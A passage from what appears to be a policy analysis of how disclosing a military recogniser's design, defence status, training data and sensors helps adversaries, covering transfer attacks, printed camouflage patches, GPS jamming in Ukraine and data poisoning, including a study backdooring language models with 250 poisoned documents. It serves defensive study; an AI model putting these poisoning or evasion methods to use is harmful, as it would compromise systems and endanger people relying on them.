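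| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack (points) | CW-EOT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Architecture family, but not the backbone | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Shared training pictures helped too, especially with CW-EOT. A state that says only that its recogniser is a convolutional network therefore gives away the least useful fact in the table. Naming the exact backbone or the pretraining helps an attacker more, and owners may not think of the pretraining as a secret. These figures compare a right guess with a wrong one, so they overstate the harm of disclosure if the opponent would have guessed right anyway. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues thought the family was almost certain to be convolutional. Now that transformers are common, an opponent learns a little more from being told the family.

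The averages apply to an attacker who picks a surrogate blindly and gets one try. Mamede and colleagues also counted how often at least one surrogate produced a successful attack. This happened for 64 per cent of pictures on average, even after they excluded every surrogate that shared the target's backbone or its full set of manipulated training pictures. They conclude that secrecy about the model and data isn't enough against an attacker who can probe the target.

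This is too pessimistic for most military targets. Mamede and colleagues say the 64 per cent is an upper bound, and for most of the detectors it allows 60 versions of each picture, one for each combination of 30 surrogate models and two attacks. A customer of an online detector could submit all 60 to find out which works, but an army can't test 60 paint schemes for a truck against a hostile drone.

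An army that had a drone's weights could test 60 paint patterns on its own computers and then paint a truck once. Success rates alone understate this benefit, because an army with only a surrogate model can use it to find a possible attack but not to confirm that the attack will work on the drone. The weights are therefore worth protecting even if attacks transfer fairly well from surrogates.

Secrecy about the architecture is harder to rely on. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked seven detectors and found that attacks calculated on a single detector worked mainly on others in the same architecture family. Three of the detectors use CLIP, a publicly available vision model. Attacks calculated on one of these lowered the scores of the other two by at least 78 per cent, but hardly affected two detectors with convolutional networks. When the researchers calculated attacks on six detectors at once,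 they no longer needed to know the family of the seventh, and its score fell by 55 to 98 per cent, depending on which detector they left out.

That result makes the method look more effective than it is, because most of the detectors they left out had a close relative among the six. The attack lowered scores by 20 to 81 per cent on five separately trained detectors that the researchers had not used to prepare it, but by only 13 to 28 per cent on four simpler ones. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) likewise found that attacks on a robot-control model grew weaker as the surrogate's design differed more from the target's. An owner has more reason to keep a design secret if it is unusual than if it is adapted from a standard network.

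However, attacks are getting better at transferring between model designs. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) compared an older and a newer attack on detectors that locate and name objects. When the target had a different backbone from the surrogate, the older attack succeeded 16 per cent of the time and the newer one 74 to 84 per cent. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), attacks calculated on a convolutional network fooled four transformer models 86.5 per cent of the time on average, almost 14 percentage points more than the best earlier method. *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports success rates of 94 and 84 per cent on two transformer models.

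People who invent an attack also choose what to compare it with, so these figures may overstate its advantage. But the trend is clear enough to matter for a system that will stay in service for ten years. Hiding the backbone might give the system's owner 20 points of protection today but much less by the time the system is retired.

### Revealing that a model is defended

An owner can also disclose whether a model is defended without disclosing its design. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested how much this fact alone helps an attacker. They ran nine attacks with 181 models, using some as surrogates and the rest as targets. The models classified images from either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes. They were more accurate than RAND's toy model, and the undefended CIFAR-10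 targets classified 94 per cent of images correctly before any attack.

Attackers generally did better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, undefended surrogates caused an average error rate of 77 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the best defended surrogate. Against defended models, defended surrogates did better by a much smaller margin, with rates of 19 to 21 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for undefended ones. The pattern was the same on ImageNet. Two of the weaker attacks didn't always follow it.

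Fenaux and colleagues treat the choice as a game. The defender decides whether to use a defended model, the attacker decides whether to use a defended surrogate, and the attacker's payoff is the percentage of pictures that the target then gets wrong. For VNI-FGSM, an extension of the fast gradient sign method, the ImageNet payoffs are:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
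|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Suppose first that the defender hides its choice and uses an undefended model with probability q. The attacker can then expect an error rate of

30.01 + 28.15q with an undefended surrogate, or
36.41 − 1.57q with a defended one.

The defender wants to minimise the larger of these two numbers, which is smallest when they are equal. That gives q = 6.40 ÷ 29.72, or 21.53 per cent, and an error rate of 36.07 per cent.

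Now suppose the defender has to reveal its choice before the attacker picks a surrogate. If the defender reveals an undefended model, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate and succeeds on 58.16% of pictures. If it reveals a defended model, the attacker succeeds on 36.41%. The defender therefore always defends its model, and revealing the choice raises the attacker's success rate by 0.34 percentage points, or about one picture in 300.

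The defender may leave its model undefended because defended ImageNet models have an error rate about 4 points higher even when nobody attacks them, and the payoffs include those errors. If the payoffs counted only the errors that the attack adds, defending would always be better in this game, and revealing the choice would not harm the defender. The 0.34 points therefore come from the defence's side effect on accuracy as much as from anything the attacker learns.

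Across the nine attacks and two image datasets, the defender did worse in 11 of 18 cases when the choice was revealed. The largest loss was 1.04 points, for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. If the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues see this as evidence that transparency can "non-trivially damage" a model's robustness, because the attacker gained from learning so little about the model. Revealing even one fact can help an attacker, but a loss of this size would rarely justify hiding something that helped prevent accidents.

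### Announcing the odds

Transparency causes even this small loss only if the defender reveals which model it has drawn. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so a defender that has chosen the best odds of using each model can announce them without losing anything. If the defender publishes that it uses an undefended model 21.53 per cent of the time, the attacker still gets 36.07 with either surrogate, because the defender chose those odds to make the two equal.

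If the defender kept drawing at those odds and revealed each result, the attacker would match it every time and could expect

0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 41.09

That is 5 points worse for the defender than keeping the result of the draw secret. A defender who must reveal each draw does better to always defend, which brings the error rate back to 36.41. Fenaux and colleagues only allow a transparent defender to commit to a single option in this way. Their finding is therefore about revealing which model is in use, and it doesn't show that a defender loses anything by explaining how it chooses.

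This suggests that a military could disclose which kinds of recogniser it owns and how often it flies each kind, provided that it keeps secret which one is currently on board. It would have to choose a model at random again often enough, and the opponent must not be able to tell the models apart by watching. For a missile seeker that carries one model for its whole service life, the choice is made only once, and the odds stop mattering as soon as the opponent learns which model was chosen. The zero-sum assumption is also too simple for some errors, because both sides may lose if a recogniser mistakes an airliner for a bomber.

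A more serious objection is that the comparison assumes an attacker who would choose a good surrogate without the disclosure. Fenaux and colleagues point out that earlier tests of transfer used only undefended surrogates. An attacker who copied those tests would score 30.01 against a defended ImageNet model, and learning that the model was defended would add 6.4 points. On CIFAR-10 the gain would be almost 14 points. Disclosure therefore helps an attacker more if they would otherwise have chosen the wrong surrogate, although they could also correct that mistake by reading Fenaux and colleagues.

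Awad and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker doesn't need to know whether a target is defended. In their tests, defended targets were 13 per cent accurate under attacks from defended surrogates and 48 per cent accurate under attacks from ordinary ones. For undefended targets, the figures were 27 and 33 per cent. A defended surrogate worked better against both kinds of target, so announcing that a target was defended would not have changed the attacker's best choice.

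The two studies may not conflict. Awad and colleagues used a single attack that could change each pixel by up to 16, compared with 4 in Fenaux and colleagues' ImageNet tests. The defended models in Awad and colleagues' study had trained only on changes of up to 2. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), which compares many attacks, also warns that success against ordinary models doesn't always predict success against defended ones. An owner can't assume that either the 0.34 points or the zero would apply to its own system.

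### Vehicles, radar and driving

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tests computed camouflage for vehicles, which is closer to military use than attacks involving faces and everyday photographs. The researchers prepared the patterns on two detectors, then tried them on others with different architectures. The standard detection score fell by at least 47 per cent, so hiding the architecture would have done little to protect those detectors. The patterns also lowered detectors' confidence when the researchers projected them onto 3D-printed model cars.

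Knowledge of the model helps less consistently in attacks on radar systems. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates metal reflectors that make a network misidentify a target in a radar image. Attacks calculated on a small surrogate network, AConvNet, fooled AlexNet 76.9 per cent of the time, which was higher than the white-box result. With other surrogates, attacks succeeded less often than they did with access to the target model, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest network to fool whichever surrogate was used. An opponent using a surrogate might do as well as one with the real model or much worse, and would have trouble telling which without access to the target.

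In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker has an out-of-date copy of a self-driving car's software. The researchers calculated an adversarial patch on one driving model and tested it on two versions of another that shared its backbone but differed in other parts. The patch worked about as well as when the attacker knew the target's weights. If a military publishes a retired model whose replacement has the same backbone, the old weights may be nearly as useful to an opponent as the new ones.

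None of these tests involved a full-size military vehicle, and RAND's outdoor trials, in which the attacker did know the model, went much less smoothly than its computer experiments. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the US Defense Department repeat their comparison of attackers on the models it uses. An owner that ran this comparison could find out whether naming its model's backbone would make a difference of 2 points or 20 before deciding whether to name it.

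## What knowledge of the training data adds

An opponent who learns about a recogniser's training data can build a better surrogate, find out what the data leave out, or plant altered pictures in a source that the owner will use again. Each requires different facts. To build a surrogate, the opponent wants the pictures themselves or something close to them. To find a gap, it may need only one sentence, such as a statement that the developer took all the pictures in summer. To plant pictures, it has to know where the owner will collect data next, and the existing pictures may not help.

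### The FAIL framework

The usual division into white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks puts every kind of partial knowledge under one heading. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, grade an attacker on four scales instead, whose initials spell FAIL:

| Scale | Questions about the attacker | For a vehicle recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which of the model's inputs can it read, and how exactly? | What the camera records, how much of the scene is in the frame, what preprocessing removes |
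| Algorithm | Does it know the type of model, the training method and the parameters? | The architecture and the weights |
| Instances | How much of the training set does it have, and is that enough to train a good model? | The labelled pictures |
| Leverage | Which features can it change, and with what side effects? | Paint and netting on its own vehicles, but not the drone's height |

Disclosure seldom gives an opponent new leverage, but it can show the opponent where its existing leverage would count.

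Suciu and colleagues tried the scales out on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They limited the attacker in one respect at a time and made 100 attacks in each setting:

| What limits the attacker | Success on its own model (per cent) | Success on the target (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it has the target model) | 80 | 80 |
| It can't see the outer 32% of each picture | 67 | 3 |
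| It can't see the outer 62% | 86 | 7 |
| Its surrogate has one layer fewer | 99 | 10 |
| Its surrogate has narrower layers | 82 | 20 |
| It has 70% of the training pictures | 93 | 18 |
| It has 80% of them, plus similar ones | 90 to 96 | 18 to 19 |
| It can change only 18% of each picture | 80 | 4 |
| It can change 41% | 80 | 34 |
| It can change 62% | 80 | 80 |

The gap between the two columns is a benefit of secrecy that success rates alone don't show. An attacker with 70 per cent of the pictures would have expected to succeed 93 times in 100 but succeeded 18 times.

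Suciu and colleagues conclude that attacks become much less successful when the attacker has fewer of the training pictures. Their figures only partly support this, because attackers with 70 and 80 per cent of the pictures did equally well. All of these attackers did much worse than the one who had the target model, including its weights, so the missing weights may explain more of the drop than the missing pictures. In RAND's experiment, however, an attacker with the architecture and all the data but not the weights did almost as much damage as one with everything.

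Not knowing how the target's pictures were framed hurt the attacker most. Suciu and colleagues compare this to attacking a self-driving car without knowing whether its camera has a wide or a narrow view. The figures are rough, since the attacker did slightly better when it could see less, and handwritten digits are very different from aerial photographs. But a second test, on software that detects malicious Android apps, gave a similar ranking. A poisoning attack succeeded 50 per cent of the time when the attacker had all the training apps, 27 per cent when it had a tenth of them, and 3 per cent when it knew only a fifth of the features. An owner who guards its pictures should therefore guard the accompanying technical notes, such as the height, angle and cropping of each image, just as carefully.

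### Surrogates trained on other data

*Fragile Reconstruction* tests attacks on detectors of generated pictures when the attacker lacks the right training data altogether. These detectors rebuild a picture with an image generator and measure the errors, which tend to differ between real and generated pictures. The researchers made 12 detectors by combining three detection methods with four generators as sources of fake pictures. They attacked each one, changing pixel values by up to 8.

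The attacks reduced the detector's accuracy to almost zero when the attacker had full knowledge of it. They still worked in almost every case when the attacker knew the method but had trained its surrogate on fakes from the wrong generator, and they also worked when the attacker knew the generator but not the method. When the attacker knew neither, the detector's average accuracy was between 49 and 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

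Not knowing the training data did weaken the attack, because an accuracy of zero is worse for the detector's owner than 50 per cent. A detector at zero calls every fake real and every real picture fake, so the attacker can get whichever mistake it wants. At 50 per cent, the detectors gave the same answer to everything. A vehicle recogniser that failed this way might report no tanks at all, which would suit an army trying to hide them, or it might report tanks everywhere, and an attacker without the right surrogate couldn't choose between the two.

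The study's conditions differ from those of military use. The attacker edited pixels directly, and the detectors only had to tell real pictures from fake ones. The attacker was also not entirely ignorant of the target, because the real pictures in every training set came from ImageNet and all three methods rely on reconstruction errors. An opponent with only public photographs would have data much less like the training data of a recogniser built on images from a military sensor.

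*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies the target's intrinsic vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as the two main influences on whether an attack transfers. The owner controls the target's vulnerability whether or not it publishes data. But training a surrogate requires suitable images, which are scarce for military vehicles. Releasing a large set of such images would save an opponent much more work than releasing another collection of street scenes.

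### Poisoning a source

An opponent that poisons training data often wants to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a printed patch, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, studied this threat to military vehicle detectors in *AutoDetect*. They think an enemy is unlikely to tamper directly with the images inside a military system, because armed forces protect their data and cameras with strict security. They also expect trials to expose a model that fails on a whole class of vehicle without any trigger. A patch on a tank or a building is more plausible because it enters the system through the owner's camera.

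The patch can act as a trigger only if the model has already learned to respond to it. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that attackers could teach it this response through public datasets and ready-trained models. Military developers increasingly use both because developing everything from scratch is very slow and sometimes impossible. Liezenga and colleagues assume that nobody checks every picture in a large public dataset. The red stars in Starck and colleagues' example would be even harder to find, because the pictures would be genuine and their labels correct.

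Liezenga and colleagues collected 1,456 public photographs of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They inserted a patch into some of the training pictures and changed the labels to "military truck", then tested whether the patch would make a detector report a truck. With 20 per cent of the pictures altered, the attack succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time. At 30 per cent, it succeeded between 17 and 39 per cent of the time, depending on the detector and the size of the patch. At 40 per cent, it succeeded between 35 and 52 per cent of the time.

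By then the detectors performed much worse on clean pictures. Their scores, which combine missed and false detections, had fallen from about 94 to between 62 and 77 out of 100. They also often mistook other vehicles for trucks when there was no patch, so the wrong labels may have caused more of the mistakes than the patch did. An owner that tested such a model on correctly labelled pictures would probably notice the problem.

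The researchers also built AutoDetect, a tool that screens for altered pictures before training. It compresses and rebuilds each picture, then looks for a small square that came out unusually badly, since patches look unlike most real scenes. On the military photographs, it rated a picture with a patch as more suspicious than a clean one about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the best existing tool they tried. It needed only 99 clean pictures from the military set to learn what normal errors look like.

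AutoDetect barely did better than guessing when the patch was 10 or 15 pixels wide in a 320-pixel picture. In tests by Liezenga and colleagues, a 10-pixel patch gave the most successful attack at the 30 per cent level, although they doubt that such small patches matter. They also inserted every patch by computer, so nobody knows how well the tool would find a real patch photographed in rain or at an angle. Half of their test pictures contained a patch. If only 250 pictures in 100,000 did, and the tool wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the clean ones, an analyst would have to go through about 5,000 false alarms to find the patched pictures.

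### How few poisoned examples are enough

An attacker might well need to plant only a few hundred examples. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training text in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

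Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave finished models further training on a smaller dataset. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A larger training set therefore doesn't protect a model by itself, and it gives an attacker more places to plant poisoned examples.

Percentages exaggerate the difference between this result and the 20 to 40 per cent that Liezenga and colleagues needed, because even 40 per cent of their small collection is fewer than 600 pictures. It is unknown whether the number would stay that low for a military dataset of a million pictures, and text results may not carry over to images. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, and further training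 on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors.

If a few hundred examples are enough, an opponent needs to control only a small part of a source, but it has to find one that the owner will use. The harm from naming a source therefore depends on how easily the opponent could have guessed it. A state that admits to using Wikipedia reveals almost nothing. Naming a small website where enthusiasts post photographs of military vehicles is much riskier, because the opponent can concentrate its effort there. Naming the contractor who labels the pictures is similarly risky because, as Souly and colleagues note, an attacker could infiltrate the firms that supply data for further training.

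An opponent can't alter pictures that the owner has already copied and stored securely, so naming an old source is harmless unless the owner collects from it again for the next version of the system. A state could therefore describe last year's sources quite fully and keep this year's secret.

### Gaps in the data, and the case of MSTAR

A gap in the data is hard to infer from a sample. Suciu and colleagues note that an attacker with part of the data may target gaps that exist in its own copy but not in the owner's full set. An opponent can't conclude from ten thousand released pictures without snow that the owner has no pictures of snow, but could learn this from a short statement that the data contain none. For this purpose, a one-page description of the data can be more useful to an opponent than a large sample. Even then, the opponent knows only where the recogniser might fail, because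 models sometimes work in conditions that were missing from their training data.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, deliberately released one set of recognition data, which researchers have been able to use for three decades. MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) contains 14,557 radar images of ten types of military vehicle, taken from an aircraft in the 1990s. The Air Force Research Laboratory lists it on its public Sensor Data Management System.

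MSTAR became the standard test for recognising vehicles in radar images. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on it. Liu and colleagues work at China's National University of Defense Technology, so the release of MSTAR has been useful to researchers in a rival's military. They have since built a successor dataset with 194,324 images of 40 types of vehicle. The release helps with building a recogniser, which is different from defeating an American one, but public radar images help with attacks too. The attack in *SAIPAS*, for instance, needed surrogate networks, and training those requires labelled radar images.

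Results on MSTAR, for recognisers or for attacks on them, are not a good guide to results in the field. Recent methods correctly identify almost 99 per cent of the MSTAR vehicles, but under very favourable conditions. Each vehicle is in the centre of its image, on grass, and most of the public images come from a single location and two similar viewing angles. Liu and colleagues found that methods that did well on earlier datasets failed some harder tests, such as those that changed the scene or the viewing angle.

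MSTAR also has a less obvious flaw. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* reports that some methods classified its images well even with the vehicles hidden, so they must have been using something else in the image, probably the ground around the vehicle. An attack on such a network might work by disrupting its use of the background, and would then fail against a recogniser that relies on the vehicle itself.

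Outside researchers could find this flaw because they had the images; a list of the vehicles and angles would not have revealed it. Owners of later datasets have been more cautious. The US makers of SAMPLE, which pairs real radar images with simulated ones, have cleared only part of it for public release. *Military Ground Targets Database (MGTD) for SAR ATR* (Balleri, Aouf and colleagues, 2019) offers radar images of model military vehicles as a fair basis for comparing methods, but the files are under permanent embargo and available only on request. This prevents casual copying of the images, but it also means fewer people will look for their faults.

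### Telling users what the data cover

One argument for disclosing gaps in the training data is that the people who use a system need to know about them. A commander who learns that the training images show only grassland has a reason not to trust the system in a desert, and an ally can keep its troops away from places where the recogniser has not been trained on images of their vehicles.

The reply is right about users and allies, but it doesn't justify publication, because the owner can inform both in confidence. Publication needs another reason, such as the safety of people the owner can't brief, including aid convoys and the crews of civilian ships. Measured failure rates are more useful to them than a description of the data, from which they can learn only that nobody has trained the system for their situation.

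The leverage scale helps an owner decide which gaps in the training data it can publish. An opponent can repaint its tanks, so the owner should keep quiet about missing paint schemes. The opponent can't produce snow but can wait for winter, so missing winter data is also worth hiding if the war might last that long. The opponent has much less control over the angle at which a drone views its vehicles from above, although it can park them under trees or against walls.

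Gaps in the coverage of civilian objects are probably the best candidates for publication. If the training data contain no ambulances from a particular country, the recogniser may misclassify one as a military truck. An army trying to hide its trucks gains little from knowing this, though it might try to provoke such an error to embarrass the owner. But the country's health ministry could send the owner photographs of its ambulances to fill the gap.

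## How knowledge of sensors helps jamming, spoofing and camouflage

A recognition model can only use the data its sensor provides. Suppose a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out other signals, floods a radar so thoroughly that the radar's reading is the same whether or not there is a tank in the field. The model then gives the same answer in both cases, however well its developer trained it.

Jamming is seldom that complete, but the same reasoning sets a limit when it is partial:

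detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ D

Here D measures how much the readings with a tank differ statistically from the readings without one. It is 0 when the two are impossible to tell apart and 1 when they never overlap. A better model can get closer to the limit, but only a better sensor or a weaker jammer can raise it. Retraining can help against most adversarial examples because they leave D high and exploit a model that uses its readings poorly.

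Knowing which sensors a system depends on can help an opponent more than knowing the model's design. If a drone navigates by satellite signals alone, an opponent who blocks those signals stops it from navigating, whichever model the owner installs. Knowledge of the sensors also stays useful for longer. The owner can replace software quickly, but changing a receiver means designing and buying new hardware and fitting it to every aircraft.

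Jamming has drawbacks that camouflage paint doesn't. The opponent needs a powerful enough transmitter in the right place, and its signal gives away its position. Operators also often notice that they have lost a signal, whereas a patch that hides a truck from a model triggers no alarm. Spoofing is harder to notice than jamming but requires more exact knowledge. Disclosing a frequency band can help an opponent build a jammer, but a spoofer would also want to know the form of the signal.

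### Settings held back for war

Armed forces had to keep adversaries from learning how to defeat their radars and radios long before they used machine learning. One method is the wartime reserve mode. The official US definition covers characteristics and operating procedures of sensors, communications, navigation aids, threat recognition, weapons and countermeasures. To qualify, a characteristic or procedure must help in war if opposing commanders don't know about it or misunderstand it beforehand, and it must be one that an enemy could exploit or neutralise if they knew about it in advance.

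For a radar, the idea works roughly like this:

1. In peacetime the crew uses ordinary settings, and the opponent's listening stations record the pulses.
2. The opponent's engineers work out how the radar behaves and program their jammers to counter it.
3. When war starts, the crew switches to frequencies or pulse patterns that it has never used where the opponent could hear them.
4. The opponent has to record the new signals, analyse them and reprogram its jammers while the fighting goes on.

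A reserve mode is most useful the first time it is switched on, like the devices Brodie would have hidden and Swire's covered pit. Its secret settings also work somewhat like a cryptographic key, although the choice of settings is limited because a radar can't transmit outside the frequency range of its antenna and transmitter. An opponent who knows the hardware therefore knows which frequencies to monitor.

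The definition includes threat recognition, so a recogniser's settings could qualify too. Machine learning complicates this because a model trained on images from the radar's ordinary mode may misread images from the reserve mode. The owner therefore has to collect training data and run trials in the reserve mode without letting anyone intercept the signals, or rely on simulation. Test results shared with allies in peacetime might also cover only the ordinary mode. If the recogniser makes different mistakes after the switch, allied troops will be relying on figures that no longer apply.

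The precedent supports secrecy about settings that the owner can hold back until a war and still use effectively. It gives much less support to secrecy about ordinary settings, which an opponent can record whenever the radar is on. It is also little help for sensors with no alternative settings, such as satellite-navigation receivers, which have to listen on the frequencies that the satellites use.

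### Satellite-guided weapons in Ukraine

Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell, has such a receiver and uses GPS, the US satellite-navigation system, to steer towards its target. A confidential Ukrainian report covers nearly 3,000 of these shells, which Ukrainian crews fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent in August, according to Kyiv Post's summary of a New York Times article.

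According to the report, its data for the later months were incomplete. Ukraine's counteroffensive was also well under way by August, so the targets and firing conditions may have changed. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, but two artillery commanders said the Ukrainian military had stopped using Excalibur and the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb, another American guided weapon, according to a New York Times article carried by The Japan Times (2024). Both weapons had performed well at first but became less effective as Russian forces adapted.

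Russian jamming also affected the satellite-guided HIMARS rocket system, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal. *Jamming JDAM*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses leaked US documents suggesting that the jamming was making some JDAMs, American satellite-guided bombs, miss their targets.

Russia could learn from public sources that these weapons depended on GPS. RUSI recounts that the US armed forces wanted an all-weather guided bomb after the 1991 Gulf War and built the JDAM around GPS. An April 2023 Kyiv Post analysis described Excalibur as GPS-aided. Yet more than half of the Excalibur shells were still hitting their targets in January 2023, so knowing about the dependency was not enough to defeat them. Their hit rate fell over several months, which suggests that Russian forces found effective ways to jam them largely by trial, perhaps with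 help from captured shells. The hit rates can't show how much each contributed.

In this case, the first premise of the argument against disclosure fails for the fact that a shell uses GPS, because the opponent already knew that. It is more likely to hold for details of how the receiver behaves under jamming, such as how strong the interference must be and what the shell does once it loses the signal. With those details, the Russians might have needed weeks instead of months. An army short of artillery would have good reason to keep them secret.

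The case also shows that a sensor dependency can be hard to fix, and that an owner can evidently foresee the weakness and still have no fix ready. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian electronic warfare jams some US weapons in Ukraine* (2024), another summary of the Washington Post's reporting, says that Washington stopped delivering Excalibur after the Ukrainians reported the problem. It also quotes an unnamed senior US official as saying that the Pentagon had expected Russian electronic warfare to defeat some precision-guided weapons.

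These weapons are only a partial guide to military AI, because their failures came from satellite guidance rather than a trained model. But a drone that needs satellite navigation to reach its search area can fail in the same way, and its recogniser cannot find the target if the drone is searching the wrong area.

### Printed patches seen from the air

Camouflage also targets what a sensor can detect, even when the pattern was computed against a particular model. The pattern on the vehicle's roof must still work after the air and the lens have changed how it appears in the image. Zhang and colleagues tested this outdoors with a Jeep, a drone and a professional drone photographer.

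Researchers trained three detection models, one on satellite images of towns, one on overhead images of cars, and one on drone images of a Humvee in the desert. They assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of each model and computed printable patches, including one meant to work at different sizes. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models.

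They then printed the patches, attached them to the Jeep or laid them on the ground along its route, and filmed the Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet. Without patches, the models located the Jeep in most frames, although the one trained on satellite images often labeled it a building. At about 100 feet, the patches made models detect the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve their patterns.

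Simple geometry explains much of this. The number of pixels across a patch is roughly

n = k · w / R

where w is the patch's width, R is its distance from the camera, and k depends on the lens and the image sensor. If an attack needs a certain number of pixels to work, the patch must grow in proportion to the distance. With the same camera, a pattern one metre wide that works from 100 feet would have to be 250 metres wide to work from 25,000 feet. A surveillance aircraft would carry a longer lens, which increases k and makes the necessary patch smaller. Zhang and colleagues still expect that an attacker would need patches at least the size of football fields at realistic distances, which rules them out for anything that moves.

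An attacker who has the model's weights still can't tell how large to print the patch without R and k, which describe the sensor and how its owner uses it. Disclosing these facts doesn't always help the opponent. A state that says its aircraft search from 25,000 feet mainly tells the other side that printed patches aren't worth trying. Revealing that its drones come down to 80 feet to confirm a target would be more harmful.

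The test covered only one method of computing patches, and its models already had difficulties. None had learned a "Jeep" class, and two had not trained on desert scenes. Someone with a bigger budget might make patches that work from somewhat higher up, but more computing can't restore detail that the camera doesn't record.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues add an argument meant to hold even against an almost perfect patch. Suppose that it hides a moving vehicle in 99 per cent of frames and that the camera records 30 frames a second. The average time between detections is then

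1 ÷ (0.01 × 30) = 3.3 seconds

They consider this often enough for a clever algorithm to track the vehicle. At 50 kilometres an hour, the vehicle would travel about 46 metres between detections.

In a note, they say that the estimate assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that the result in one frame has no bearing on the next. But in real video, neighbouring frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and show almost the same picture, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The outdoor test also suggests that errors are correlated, because the patch's effect depended heavily on the drone's height, which changes slowly.

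To see how much this matters, suppose that each result lasts for a fixed time before chance decides again, still with a 99 per cent chance of hiding the vehicle:

| How long each result lasts | Average time between detections |
|---|---|
| One frame | 3.3 seconds |
| 1 second | 100 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 1,000 seconds, or almost 17 minutes |

The detector still finds the vehicle in 1 per cent of frames in every row, but in the last row the detections come in bursts of 300 frames. Each burst is strong evidence that a vehicle is there, but the detector's owner then loses track of it for a quarter of an hour.

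Even with independent frames, a single detection among a hundred misses looks much like a false alarm. If the tracking software waited for two detections in a row, the average wait would rise from 3.3 seconds to more than five minutes. The 3.3-second estimate is therefore close to the best case for the owner. But it also assumes that the attacker succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and no printed patch came near that rate above 100 feet, so the conclusion that moving vehicles are hard to hide this way may well be right.

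The calculation also shows why an owner might keep its tracking rule secret. An opponent who knows how many detections it takes to raise an alarm can work out how effective a patch has to be, and may find that a mediocre one is enough.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Printed patches work when the camera is close enough. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested them on software that finds cars in overhead pictures, and compared attackers who knew about the defence with attackers who didn't. Most of the pictures came from a fixed camera overlooking a side street. They used 780 of these to adapt a publicly known detector, YOLOv3, to the scene and 63 to test it.

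Their defence, also called ARMOR, changes how the developer trains the detector. In part of the training, the developer blacks out everything except the cars so that the detector can't rely on the background. The developer also puts patches of random coloured pixels on the cars so that the detector learns to recognise a car with something on its roof. In a final stage, the developer mixes the original pictures back in. Without this stage, the detector reported many cars that weren't there.

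The less-informed attacker had the detector's publicly available starting version and the owner's training pictures, but didn't know the defence. The better-informed attacker also had the finished detector's weights and knew how its developer had defended it. Wang and colleagues measured the detector's average confidence that each car was an object, on a scale from 0 to 1. Detectors usually ignore anything below 0.5. They repeated the test with drone pictures of a car park:

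| Detector | No patch | Less-informed attacker | Better-informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| ARMOR, street | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary, car park | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| ARMOR, car park | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The value of secrecy depended on how close the detector already was to failing. On the street, the ordinary detector's average confidence was below the 0.5 threshold whether or not the attacker knew its weights, so keeping them secret would not have saved it. In the car park, keeping the weights secret held the average just above the threshold. With ARMOR, an attacker's knowledge of the defence lowered average confidence by 0.11 on the street and by only 0.02 in the car park, and both averages stayed above 0.5. The owner of a detector this robust can disclose more about it, as Kerckhoffs's principle would suggest.

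The margin is smaller than it appears in the table. Wang and colleagues tried five variations of the better-informed attack on the street pictures, and the results ranged from 0.66 down to 0.48. The most damaging variation started from a random pattern instead of the less-informed attacker's patch. An outsider trying to defeat the defence might find a more damaging one. The results are also averages across cars, so even at an average of 0.62 some cars probably fell below the threshold.

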